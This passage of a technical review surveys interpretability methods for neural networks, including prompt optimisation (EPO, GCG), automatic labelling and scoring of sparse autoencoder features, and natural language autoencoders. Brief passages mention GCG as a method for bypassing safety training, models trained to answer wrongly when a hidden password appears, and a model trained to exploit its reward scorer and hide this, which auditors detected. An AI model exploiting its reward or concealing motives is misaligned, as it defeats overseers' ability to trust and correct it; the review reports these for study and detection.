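Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, and that explaining a neuron by the word that activates it most captures only about 3% of its potential activation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because BERT normally receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so an activation of 42.5 may have little to do with how the neuron responds to text. The researchers used no regularisation and acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs like those in image models. They also tested words one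 at a time, so a neuron that responds to a word only in a certain context would have seemed unresponsive.

The method worked better for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers found the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised a vector for the whole group. With 250 neurons, the word closest to the vector was the original 67% of the time, but with 10 neurons it never was. They suggest that BERT may encode a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons. However, they used the word to choose the neurons, and the activations of 250 neurons carry far more information about a word than those of 10. Optimisation can therefore recover a word from the activations of enough neurons, but this doesn't show that those neurons form a unit in the network.

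### Swapping one token at a time

Later methods keep the input as real tokens throughout. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training, uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted it to find readable text that activates a feature. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), starts from random 12-token prompts and repeats these steps:

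1. For each position in a prompt, use the gradient to estimate how the objective would change if each token in the vocabulary stood there.
2. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by a promising alternative.
4. Run the network on the copies and keep the best.

The last step is necessary because the gradient predicts the effect of a small change, while swapping a token is a large one.

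The objective is

L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

where f(t) is the feature's activation on prompt *t* and C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely a language model finds the text. To compute it, the program takes the probability of each token given the earlier ones and averages −ln p over the prompt. Ordinary text has a low cross-entropy and gibberish has a high one.

Suppose prompt A has an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 8, and prompt B has an activation of 7 and a cross-entropy of 3. A typical token has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 in A and 1 in 20 in B. At λ = 0.5, A scores higher, with 10 − 4 = 6 against 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 for B. At λ = 1, B scores higher, with 7 − 3 = 4 against 10 − 8 = 2 for A. The scores are equal at λ = 0.6.

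The right value of λ depends on the scale of the activations. If the activations were 100 and 70 instead, A would score higher until λ reached 6. EPO therefore keeps eight prompts, each with a different λ between 0.1 and 10, and gives the researcher results ranging from readable to strongly activating. For one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights, one result was "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", with an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of 4.4. The strongest prompt reached an activation of 6.71, but its cross-entropy was about 12.

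A neuron in layer 10 of the same model responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO found that it also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "ie example, if", which a search of ordinary text would be unlikely to turn up. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. However, the best activation varied greatly, from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs. Thompson and colleagues also note that many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5, so the label "example" fits only the neuron's stronger responses.

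### Generated prompts compared with real text

The advantage of generated prompts over top-activating examples depends on how readable the prompts have to be. Twelve-token extracts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts activated the "example" neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the best of 500 million tokens from the Pile. Thompson and colleagues also tested 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found stronger activations than a search of 100 million tokens. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the two methods performed roughly equally, though the real text tended to do slightly better.

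In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on a benchmark that includes 205 SAE features from two language models. They chose features that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The benchmark counts only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

Two of the methods are new versions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to write variations on the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and uses another language model to rewrite much of the rest. Another method uses GPT-4o alone, prompted with a description of each feature and its top-activating examples. The table gives results for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with activations divided by the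 highest one recorded in a collection of real text.

| Method | Features where it beat the real examples | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.79 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.56 |
| EPO | 96% | 3.11 |
| GCG | 69% | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% | 0.45 |
| Real examples | – | 0.85 |

The win rates are more reliable than the means. Dividing by the highest recorded activation should have limited the scores of real examples to 1, but one scored 35, so some of the recorded activations must not match those measured in the experiment.

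Graham and colleagues found a trade-off between activation and fluency. GPT-4o wrote fluent text that activated the features weakly, while GCG's text activated them strongly but mostly fell outside the permitted cross-entropy range. The EPO methods came closest to achieving both. This range was generous, since its upper limit of 9 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,000. That may partly explain why EPO's advantage over real text was so much larger in this study than in Thompson and colleagues' study, which used a limit of 6, although the studies also used different models and kinds of feature.

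Some of the generated text corrected a misleading impression of what a feature responds to. For one feature, the top-activating examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with text that mentioned famous people from the past. Another feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description was misleading. GPT-4o followed the description and failed to activate the feature, while the EPO methods found inputs that did.

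Swapping single tokens gives a search no guidance when partly correct text has no effect. Another part of the benchmark exposed this basic weakness using passwords. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained a password, then used EPO to look for text that made wrong answers more likely. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found one of two or three tokens.

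### Whether fluency helps people

There is only weak evidence that readable text is easier to interpret. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) asked three raters, one of them an author, to rate prompts for 60 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B on a scale from 1 to 5. GCG prompts got about the same ratings with a fluency penalty (λ = 1) as without one. Prompts that activated the feature more strongly tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645 for the version without a penalty). The team's own method, ADAPT, produced significantly clearer prompts. It builds many short prompts from likely next tokens, then refines them in separate groups so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

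The raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top-activating examples. They were judging whether the prompt matched a known pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern or predicting responses to new text. The penalty may also have been too weak to matter, because most of the features came from the model's last three layers, where activations tend to be much larger and a fixed λ has less influence.

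When Cardoso and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising λ as far as 9, the search found weaker activations. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar problem in reconstructing a prompt from the text that a model wrote in response to it. A fluency penalty removed some of the strange tokens but made the reconstructed prompt less similar in effect to the original.

The choice between activation and fluency also changes which method looks best. When Cardoso and colleagues compared activations without considering fluency, GCG beat EPO on 63% of 486 features. But within ContextBench's fluency limits, EPO beat GCG on 92%.

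### Why most researchers search a dataset instead

Most work on language models relies on top-activating examples, partly because optimisation takes more computation. Running a model over a large collection of text is slow, but one pass is enough to record the activations of every feature, whereas optimisation needs a separate run for each one. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so it would need about 15 days for the 16,384 features that an SAE provides for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and more than a year for all 26 layers.

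Real examples are also readable without any penalty, and searching a fixed dataset returns the same examples every time. Token swapping, by contrast, often gets stuck. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, the final activations of GCG runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20% of the highest activation in real text.

Optimisation is more competitive when a researcher cares about only a few features, or about a combination that real text rarely contains. For example, ADAPT can maximise two features together. Given one feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", a reference to the character Tony Stark.

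For large sets of features, researchers usually then have a language model summarise each feature's top-activating examples in a short label. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the labelling model passages ranked by activation, with the active words marked. Any bias in the choice of passages will carry over to the label.

### One neuron, three meanings

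Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the choice of dataset can mislead. They recorded BERT's final-layer activations for about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common.

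Neuron 221 was not unusual, as neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers asked pairs of annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

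Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and within a region, sentences about similar things lie close together. Suppose the space has only two dimensions, and a neuron's activation is the first coordinate. In the Quora dataset, questions about songs lie around (3, 5) and questions about maths around (1, 6). In the Wikipedia dataset, sentences about historical events lie around (3, −5) and those about sport around (1, −4). The neuron's top examples will be about songs in Quora and history in Wikipedia, with activations of about 3 in both. Each set of examples looks coherent because it comes from one cluster, but increasing the first coordinate further need not lead to more songs or more history.

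The annotators were another source of error because some found patterns much more readily than others. Unusual sentences also kept reappearing, and one of them, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted even after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora sentences.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers tested whether a given word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, but a pattern in one dataset is poor evidence that a direction has a consistent meaning.

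The results for random directions are a particular problem for the usual practice. If people find a pattern in the top examples of an arbitrary direction as often as in those of a neuron, finding a pattern for a neuron doesn't show that it is a meaningful unit. Researchers therefore need to compare their features with random directions, and to check that an explanation holds in datasets other than the one it came from, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

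Pooling several datasets into one is a weaker safeguard. In most comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap, so the top ten from a pooled dataset would all come from the dataset with the higher activations and hide the pattern in the other. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relied on the variety of the Pile and checked that its top-activating prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. It studied neurons that predict a particular next token, which may behave more consistently than others, but it acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

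The original experiment used BERT's summary of a whole sentence and predates the use of SAEs on language models. SAE features may be less prone to false patterns. Every direction has ten highest sentences in every dataset, even if none of them activates it strongly, but an SAE feature should be zero throughout a dataset that lacks the property it represents. However, a feature that represents two properties could still show a different one in each dataset.

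*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples documents from several levels of activation rather than only the strongest, and includes some that don't activate the feature. It tests each explanation by asking a language model to use it to predict a document's activation level. This can reveal that a feature means something different at lower activations, but it would miss a second meaning that never occurs in the sampled documents.

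## Labelling features automatically and scoring the labels

An SAE for one layer of a language model can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label by hand. A program can write the labels, but checking them by hand would be almost as slow as writing them. Researchers have therefore also automated the checking, which raises the question of how far to trust the resulting scores.

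### Matching units to a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) described an early automatic method for image networks in *Network Dissection*. They combined several annotated datasets into one, Broden, which covers more than 1,000 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most annotations mark individual pixels, so they show exactly where in a photograph a concept such as a lamp appears.

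For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset, and marks the regions above it. It then compares these regions with the annotations for each concept:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one)

This ratio is called intersection over union. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 200 pixels belong to both. The score is 200/2,300, or about 0.09. The unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

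The method can't find a concept that is missing from its list, so it gives the unit the nearest available label or none. For one unit in a version of AlexNet that recognises places, the program's label was "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". For units that people could interpret, crowdworkers judged whether labels described the image patches that activated the unit most. They accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of human-written ones in the first layer, and 71% and 91% in the fifth. Broden's colours and textures covered only a minority of the early units.

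Even with a longer list of concepts, the program could easily label the dog-and-car unit described earlier as a dog detector, because it keeps only one concept per unit and uses only the top 0.5% of activations. Chiaburu and colleagues describe two later methods that loosen the restriction to a fixed list. CLIP-Dissect accepts any list of words and needs no annotated images, and MILAN searches for a free-form description of the regions where a unit is active.

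Bau and colleagues also used Network Dissection to test a 2013 claim by Szegedy and colleagues that, for interpretability, there was "no distinction" between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. They randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces the units with 256 mixtures but loses no information. The number of different concepts that the program could match fell by 80%.

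Differences in the tests and networks may explain why this seems to contradict the experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which people found patterns in BERT's random directions as often as in its neurons. People can find something in common among ten sentences, whereas Network Dissection requires a direction to match a named concept across a whole dataset. AlexNet also applies a ReLU to each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units, while BERT's final layer does not end in such a function.

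### Explain, simulate and score

In 2023 Bills and colleagues introduced a method for language models that needs no list. It has three steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a feature, with the activation of each token, and writes a short label.
2. A second model, the simulator, sees only the label and some new texts. It predicts the activation of each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
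3. The program computes the correlation between the predictions *s* and the true activations *a*, which is the label's score.

The correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose four tokens have true activations of 0, 0, 8 and 10, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 6 and 10. Both averages are 4.5. The top of the fraction is 67 and the bottom is √(83 × 59), or about 70, so the score is about 0.96. Predictions half as large (0, 1, 3 and 5) would get the same score, because correlation ignores scale. And if the feature is inactive in every test text, the score is undefined, even when the simulator correctly predicts zeros throughout.

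The score depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. A common test set is half top-activating inputs and half random ones. Suppose the dog-and-car unit gets the label "dog faces". If the test contains two dogs and two unrelated pictures, the simulator predicts 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the label scores a perfect 1. Adding four car bonnets, each with a true activation of 9 but a predicted activation of 0, lowers the score to 0.43. A test limited to the strongest examples could leave out the bonnets, although they are far more common than the dogs.

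### Detection instead of simulation

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In detection scoring, a model judges only whether each text activates the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model, wrote a label from up to 15 top-activating texts. A separate copy then judged 100 texts, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random texts that did not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 50%.

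Sampling inputs at varying activation strengths reveals the error in the previous example. If the program draws the 50 activating inputs at random from all those that activate the dog-and-car unit, nearly all will be car bonnets. The label "dog faces" won't fit them, so it will score about 50%.

Random inactive texts are a weaker part of the test because very few of them resemble the feature's real targets. A label that is much too broad, such as "food" for a feature that responds only to coffee, will still classify most of them correctly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder negatives, texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also shows the explainer weaker examples as well as the strongest, and has two language models test each other's labels.

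Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive texts also hides false alarms. Suppose a feature is active in one text out of 10,000, and a judge using its label says yes to all the active texts and to 2% of the inactive ones. The label scores 99% on a balanced test, but in 10,000 ordinary texts it would produce about 200 false alarms for each correct detection. The label may still correctly describe what mainly activates the feature, but it would be of little use for finding the feature in new text.

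### A program in place of human judges

For image networks, a program can also replace the participants in the forced-choice task, without using labels. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) measured visual similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a separate trained network. Their program compares each query photograph with the nine photographs that activate the unit most, and chooses the query that is closest to any one of them.

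They checked it against human answers from the 2023 comparison of nine networks, which had cost $12,000 to collect. For units in the early layers of ResNet50, agreement reached an AUC of 0.71. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers, perhaps because units there group things that look different, such as a dog's face and a dog's tail.

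The program often got nearly every answer right, so its scores did little to distinguish units. Klindt and colleagues therefore scored each unit by the average similarity among the five photographs that activated it most. On this measure, directions they found by clustering activations were more interpretable than single neurons. But the measure only shows whether a unit's strongest inputs look alike. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published a machine interpretability score that also replaces human judges with a measure of image similarity.

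### Simulation scoring for images

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the explain, simulate and score method to SAEs in image models. The original method needs a sequence of tokens, so they divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid and had a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 patches. The explainer received captions and activations for five images that strongly activated the feature. The simulator received captions for five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and predicted the feature's activation on each of the 160 patches.

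In a model that processed photographs of birds, one feature was labelled as responding to green vegetation. The label scored 0.76, which is high for this study. But one of the patches shown to the explainer was captioned as a blue sky with white clouds, and its activation of 6 was as high as that of a green leaf. Either the caption was wrong or the label left out something that activates the feature, and the score doesn't show which. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score, too, may be due to the captions, the explainer or the simulator rather than the feature.

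Shuffling the captions for one configuration lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the scores depend on the content of the patches.

They then compared the program with people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two features, one for branches and one for water. The participants saw the images themselves, with activations marked as low, medium or high, then described each feature and predicted its activations in ten new images. The program outscored the average participant on both features, by 0.66 to 0.51 for branches and 0.88 to 0.63 for water.

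Images that were easier for the program also tended to be easier for people. Across 14 images, the correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The other six images had no activation, so their scores were undefined. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method captures explanation quality as people perceive it. The study covered only two features, both among the most active, so it can't show that the score ranks features as people would. It also excluded participants whose descriptions were missing or very vague, although failing to describe a feature is evidence that the feature is hard to understand.

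### Measures that disagree

The main experiment covered 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three image networks and three datasets. Three pairs of measures correlated strongly (above 0.6 in absolute value), so Chiaburu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the established measures correlate neither with one another nor with the simulation score. In two of those pairs, the relationship was the opposite of what the researchers expected. For example, the sparser SAEs had directions that overlapped more, although under the form of the linear representation hypothesis they adopt, sparse features should have nearly perpendicular directions.

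For each design, the table averages their published results over the nine combinations. Matching pursuit, one of the designs, repeatedly picks a direction and subtracts it from the activation. The monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

| SAE design | Features active at once | Reconstruction (R²) | Largest overlap between two directions | Monosemanticity score | Simulation score |
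|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with ReLU | 50% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Keeps the *k* largest strengths | 20% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three designs reconstruct the activations about equally well, so reconstruction quality does not reveal the large differences in simulation score. The best design also depends on which of the two interpretability measures is used, since matching pursuit ranks first on simulation and last on monosemanticity.

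Part of this disagreement follows from the formula for the monosemanticity score:

MS = Σ aᵢ · aⱼ · Sᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

The sum runs over all pairs of different images, aᵢ is the feature's activation on image *i* on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images. The formula divides by the total number of pairs, including those in which the feature is inactive. A feature that is fully active on 10% of images can therefore score at most about 0.01, even if those images are identical. This penalises the sparse features that an SAE is supposed to find. It would also explain why the network's raw activations got higher monosemanticity scores than SAE features in all four layers tested but lower simulation scores.

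The comparison has other limits. Each design has almost the same sparsity in all nine of its combinations, so a correlation with sparsity is in effect a comparison of three designs. Two of the designs are also barely sparse. Of 12,288 features, about 6,100 are active at once in the standard SAE and about 2,500 in the second, while Korznikov and colleagues used between 80 and 320 in their language-model experiments. The results show that no single measure here can replace the others, but they are weaker evidence about SAEs with the sparsity that researchers normally aim for.

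### How well random features score

A high score means little if random features also get one. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and training can't change them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and training can move them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
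- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The labels had an average detection score of 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

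The soft-frozen version is far from random, so this comparison is less damaging than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to rotate by about 37 degrees. The new direction can be 0.8 times the old one plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction found in training, so training can determine 36% of its squared length. The encoder is also fully trained, and it determines when a feature is active, which is what the labels describe.

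The frozen encoder is therefore a better baseline for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Detection scores can thus distinguish trained features from random ones on average. But 30% of this SAE's 73,728 features is about 22,000, so a researcher could list thousands of well-labelled features that were not learned in training. Their labels included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A good score for one feature, or a collection of good examples, is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found something the network uses.

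Other common tests separated the trained and frozen versions even less clearly. One test uses a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single SAE feature. In one comparison, the classifier was right 70% of the time with either the trained SAE or the frozen decoder, and 65% with the frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

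They also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, each design explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

Another baseline randomises the network under study. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues' summary of the results, average scores were similar to those for trained models in several settings, so such scores need not reflect anything the model has learned. A plausible reason is that text has structure of its own. A random network still produces different activations for "coffee" and "Tuesday", and an SAE feature that picks out one word is easy to label. A correct label may therefore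 describe the input text rather than any computation the network has learned.

### Do people agree with the machine?

Several 2026 studies checked automatic labels or scores against people, and reported close agreement:

| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *C²R* (2026) | 3 annotators, 30 features | Their predictions matched the machine judge's 97.3% of the time |
| *From Input to Output* (2026) | 2 interpretability researchers, 40 cases | Their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the system's in 38 and 37 cases |
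| *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) | 5 medical experts, 30 passages | Their averaged predictions from machine-written labels were right for 27 passages |

In *C²R*, the scores that people and the machine gave to features correlated at only 0.74, even though their individual predictions matched almost perfectly. This can happen if most test texts are so easy that everyone gives the same answer, and the differences between features depend on the few hard ones. The medical experts saw features drawn from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so their success doesn't show how well people would do with an average label.

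*From Input to Output* assessed whether an interpretation was plausible rather than whether it was correct. More generally, when people and a program evaluate the same label using the same texts, both will miss any error that those texts do not reveal.

### Labels that fail in use

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for such errors in published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Many labels held up. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active for "espresso" as well as "coffee", and for German and Japanese translations of the same passage. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

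A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently tracks a spelling, and its label describes the most common word with that spelling.

Two other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also responded to other words containing "mor". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph.

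Detection scoring would probably miss these errors. If most of the activating texts mention coffee and none of the 50 random inactive texts do, the label "references to coffee" will score close to 100%. Harder negatives chosen from similar features might not help either, because the label is wrong about texts that activate the feature. To find the error, a tester has to think of "coffin" or sample enough activating texts to include it. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate problems and did not measure how common such labels are.

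A label can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature but leave out the feature's effect on the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied these effects from the model's weights instead of example texts. They multiplied each feature's direction by the weights that turn the final activations into scores for the next token, which gave a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely. One feature of Gemma 2 9B raises the scores of "your", "yours" and their equivalents in several other languages.

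Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B version passed. These percentages don't measure how many features people can understand, because a feature that represents a broad topic could fail if its tokens are spelled differently. They also depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer.

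To check that the lists describe real effects, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. For comparison, they removed another feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had failed the test. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. They argue that features without a clear list of tokens may have other roles, such as changing which earlier words the next attention layer attends to. A label based only on activating texts would not describe such a role.

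## Translating activations into sentences

An automatic label describes a single feature. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method that describes a whole activation without first splitting it into features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to turn an activation into a short passage of text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

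### From an activation to text and back

Both models begin as copies of the target model, the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, gets a prompt to explain a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program replaces that token's embedding with the activation, scaled by a constant. The verbaliser then writes four or five short descriptions, which together form the explanation. The second, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned affine function turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

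An unmodified copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. The researchers therefore gave both models some initial training. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's answer when given the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation when given the answer. Claude saw only the text, so its answers were guesses about what the activation contained.

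The two models then train together. In the version for open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation *h*.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation *z* into an estimate ĥ(z).
3. Each explanation earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², so a smaller error means a higher reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely, and ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

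The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice between separate words.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures the result:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstructions) / (variance of the activations)

If the error is 0.3 and the variance is 1, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average activation would give 0. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

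### Why the text stays readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this objective does not require the explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. If a model had only four possible activations, the verbaliser could call them "apple", "brick", "cloud" and "drum", the reconstructor could learn the code, and the FVE would be 1. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

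The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style. A penalty then lowers its reward as its word probabilities drift from those it had after the warm start. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

To check for a private code, the researchers reworded explanations without changing their meaning, by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French, then passed them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting an explanation to remove contradictions, or compressing it to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also remove information. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found a similar result for one of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The loss from rewording an explanation was only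 2.1% of the distance to the explanation of a different activation.

These tests show that the reconstructor mostly uses what the words mean. They can't show that the explanation is true, because translating it into French preserves any false claims along with the true ones.

### Evidence that the text tracks the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose with FVE for NLAs trained on three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they compare stages of training but don't show that answering the questions requires an NLA.

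Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did arithmetic on activations and checked whether the explanations changed to match. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the verbaliser's explanation mentioned "queen". They tested about 30,000 such combinations on four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of explanations named the target word, and almost none named the subtracted one. Where the activation for "woman" alone never led the verbaliser to mention "queen", the combined activation still did 77–82% of the time. The verbalisers had trained only on single, unmodified activations, so this is good evidence that their text depends on the content of the vector.

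A harder test is whether editing the text changes what the target model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

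The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for a different layer.

The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have promoted that word. In a second experiment, the model had to name a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, even though the edit introduced no numbers. This is better evidence, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce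 it through the public version of the model.

NLAs also helped in a simulated audit. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with an NLA uncovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, this NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the same training. Some of what its explanations revealed may therefore have come from the verbaliser rather than the activation.

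### Invented details

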